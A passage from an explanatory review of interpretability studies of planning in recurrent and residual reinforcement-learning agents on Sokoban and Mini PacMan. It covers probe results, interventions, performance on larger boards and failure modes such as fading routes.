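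The ResNet's plan does not improve over an episode, because the network rebuilds it at every move. Thinking steps cannot help, since the network repeats the same computation when shown the same board again. Pacing would trap a ResNet that always takes its highest-scoring action. It would make the same choice whenever it returned to an earlier position, and so repeat the same cycle until the time limit.

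The DRC can hold a long plan, and it can also carry an unfinished plan into the next move and improve it there. The comparison shows that a network needs recurrence only for the second ability.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the ResNet's plan as causal, but they report only predictions for it and no interventions. The causal evidence comes from a different ResNet with 24 simpler blocks, which Bush and colleagues trained for 250 million steps. They call their results preliminary evidence that this network plans iteratively across its layers. Box directions became easier to decode up to about the tenth block, and agent directions up to about the sixteenth. Both then became harder to decode.

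The team drew the decoded box routes in four levels. In one, the first block's routes sent two boxes to the same target, and a later block's routes sent one of them elsewhere. By the tenth block, the plans would have solved two of the four levels.

Edits to the Cambridge ResNet were very successful at the first block, although later blocks were easier to decode. The team suggests that the network forms an initial plan in the first block and refines it in later ones. But the first block is closest to the input, and these edits used vectors four times the normal size, which strengthens the concern that an edit merely makes a square look blocked.

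### Memory in place of layers

FAR.AI's training records give only partial support to the idea that medium levels need memory, which the ResNet's weaker play on them might suggest. The ResNet needed a billion training steps to match the success rate on unfiltered levels that DRC(3,3) reached after 100 million. At those points, the ResNet solved 50.0% of medium levels and the DRC 47.9%, so the DRC had learned faster but was no better at the levels that need foresight. When each had reached 97.9% on unfiltered levels, the DRC solved 66.6% of medium levels and the ResNet 59.4%.

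Anokhin and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained convolutional LSTM networks for 50 million steps, some with memory between moves and some without, and gave them roughly equal amounts of computation per move. These are the solve rates on unfiltered test levels for the largest networks:

| Layers | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
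| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

A single layer with memory did better than sixteen layers without it. A network without memory has to do all its planning for a move in one pass through its layers, so it needs many layers. A network with memory can spread that planning over several moves. Adding layers eventually made the networks with memory worse, possibly because deep recurrent networks are harder to train.

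The decoded plans are consistent with this explanation. Anokhin and colleagues used the Cambridge method to predict the agent's later moves on 906 levels that all the probed networks had solved. They set each probe's threshold so that about 93% of its arrows were correct, then measured how many of the actual moves it found. The probes initially found more moves in an eight-layer network than in a one-layer network with a similar solve rate. The gap narrowed over the next few steps but did not close. The study includes no interventions, so it does not show that these agents use the decoded paths.

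### Levels larger than the training boards

The DRC's memory layers are convolutional, so they can run on a board of any size. The final layers only work at one size because the length of their flattened input varies with the board, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with something that works at any size.

They used the probes that read the agent's next action from a single square of the last layer. For each action *a*, the probe gives a score $p_a(q)$ at every square *q*. The team combined these into one score for the whole board:

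$$S_a = 1.21\,\underset{q}{\text{mean}}\;p_a(q)\;-\;0.06\,\max_q\, p_a(q)\;+\;0.21\,\underset{q}{\text{share}}\,[\,p_a(q) > 0\,]\;+\;b_a.$$

The last term is a constant for each action. The team fitted these numbers so that the scores reproduced the original output layers' choices on 3,000 Boxoban levels. The replacement has 135 parameters, compared with about 800,000 in the layers it replaces.

The replacement agreed with the original layers on 83% of moves in the training data and 77.9% on medium validation levels. If disagreements were independent, the two would agree on all 30 moves of a typical solution in fewer than one in a thousand levels. The modified agent still solves many levels, so most disagreements must be harmless or easy to correct. But some of its failures on larger boards may come from the replacement rather than the plan.

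The team tested the modified agent on a public collection of human-made levels:

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the original limits | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| Larger than 10 in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Larger than 10 in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels the network solved have almost four times the area of a training level, and it solved them without retraining.

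The success rate falls with size partly because the larger levels also tend to be harder. Without thinking steps, the agent solved roughly 60 levels that were larger than 10 in both dimensions, and all but about three came from Simple Sokoban, Sokoban Jr. 1 and Sokoban Jr. 2. These sets contain less than a quarter of the levels of that size. The agent solved none of the 40 levels in Nabokosmos, even though none of them is larger than 10 in both dimensions. It solved 87% of the levels in a set made for children, which has at most five boxes per level.

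Two to four thinking steps helped on most sets, and more made little difference. The exception was XSokoban, a well-known set of difficult levels, where the agent solved one level only after 128 thinking steps (384 ticks). The plan might have taken that long to form, but the team tried eight different amounts of thinking on each level, so a single success could also be luck.

### Where the routes fade

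To find the limits of the larger-board agent, the team built long but straightforward zig-zag levels, in which the agent must push boxes from the left side through a series of vertical lanes to targets on the right. The agent solved every level up to 15×15, which has five lanes, but failed at 16×16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it was given. In these larger levels, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but could not find the rest of the way.

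In their paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues traced such failures to the activations that store the routes. The activations weaken as a route grows, and on a very large board the network could not extend a route beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Training on small boards had done little to strengthen the activations for longer routes.

They then multiplied the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, and the altered network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of the dead-end level that the team had used to study how the network abandons a blocked route. The original network had solved that level at 20×20 but failed at 30×30.

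Simplified arithmetic shows why a small change to the weights could have such a large effect. Suppose each new square on a route receives 85% of the previous square's activation. After 14 squares, the activation has fallen to about a tenth. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 85% to 102%, so the signal no longer fades. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 119%, and wrong routes may then become too strong to erase. The real network has gates and limits that this arithmetic omits, but at 1.4 its plan for the 40×40 level did get stuck in a loop, and other activations changed chaotically. The paper's main text says the network solved the 40×40 level with a factor of 1.4, but the detailed account in the appendix gives 1.2.

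The repair supports the team's explanation of how routes grow, because changing the weights that carry activation from one update to the next made the routes longer. However, scaling only the kernels of the path channels did not work as well as scaling all the hidden-state weights. This fits the explanation less well, because the path channels are supposed to contain the plan. The other channels may therefore contribute more to long routes than the explanation implies.

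The DRC has learned rules for extending routes that apply to any board, but the strengths of those rules suit the distances in its training levels. On longer routes, the signal can fade before it reaches the other end, and extra thinking steps cannot fix this. A conventional search program needs more time on a larger board, but its partial routes do not fade while it runs.

### Two boxes for one target

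The agent also fails on an ordinary 10×10 board, the medium training level where it endlessly pushes two boxes on and off the same target. The reward does not encourage this, because the agent loses each point it gains and receives a penalty at every step.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a toy-block problem that Gerald Sussman described in 1973. Block C stands on block A, and block B is beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that completes one part of the goal before considering the other either puts A on B and has to take it off again to put B on C, or puts B on C and leaves A trapped at the bottom. The solution is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B, which means interrupting work on one part of the goal to do the other.

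The team reports that such failures are rare and that the agent usually handles dependencies between boxes correctly. The Cambridge team's pictures also show a network switching one of two boxes to a different target. But a general planning procedure must never assign two boxes to the same target. The failure suggests that the network finds a route for each box separately and then adjusts the routes to one another, and that this adjustment does not always converge.

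### Mini PacMan

The Cambridge team also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent eats food while ghosts chase it. Eating a power pill makes the ghosts flee for 20 turns, during which the agent can eat them. The team trained the network for 250 million steps on random 13×13 mazes.

The agent-direction label from Sokoban, which covers the rest of the episode, did not work in the second game. After some experimentation, the team found that probes could predict which squares the agent would leave within the next 16 steps. A 1×1 probe did almost as well as a 3×3 probe on this label, but the 3×3 probe did much better than the 1×1 when the label also included the direction of movement. The network may therefore store only the squares the agent will visit, or it may spread the directions over neighbouring positions in its memory.

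In the team's examples, the decoded squares usually form connected paths, often leading to a pill or a ghost that the agent can eat. The paths vary in length, large parts of them change during the game, and the agent seems to consider several at once. Bush and colleagues describe this as forward-facing planning with a changing horizon, in contrast to the Sokoban agent's plans, which extend to the end of the level. A changing horizon makes sense in this game because the ghosts keep moving, so a safe route may soon become dangerous.

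This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban. The agent is likely to visit nearby squares within 16 steps whatever it plans, so a probe could score fairly well by detecting how near each square is. The team also reports no interventions in Mini PacMan. One test would be to edit the decoded path at a fork between two equally useful pills and see whether the agent takes the other branch.
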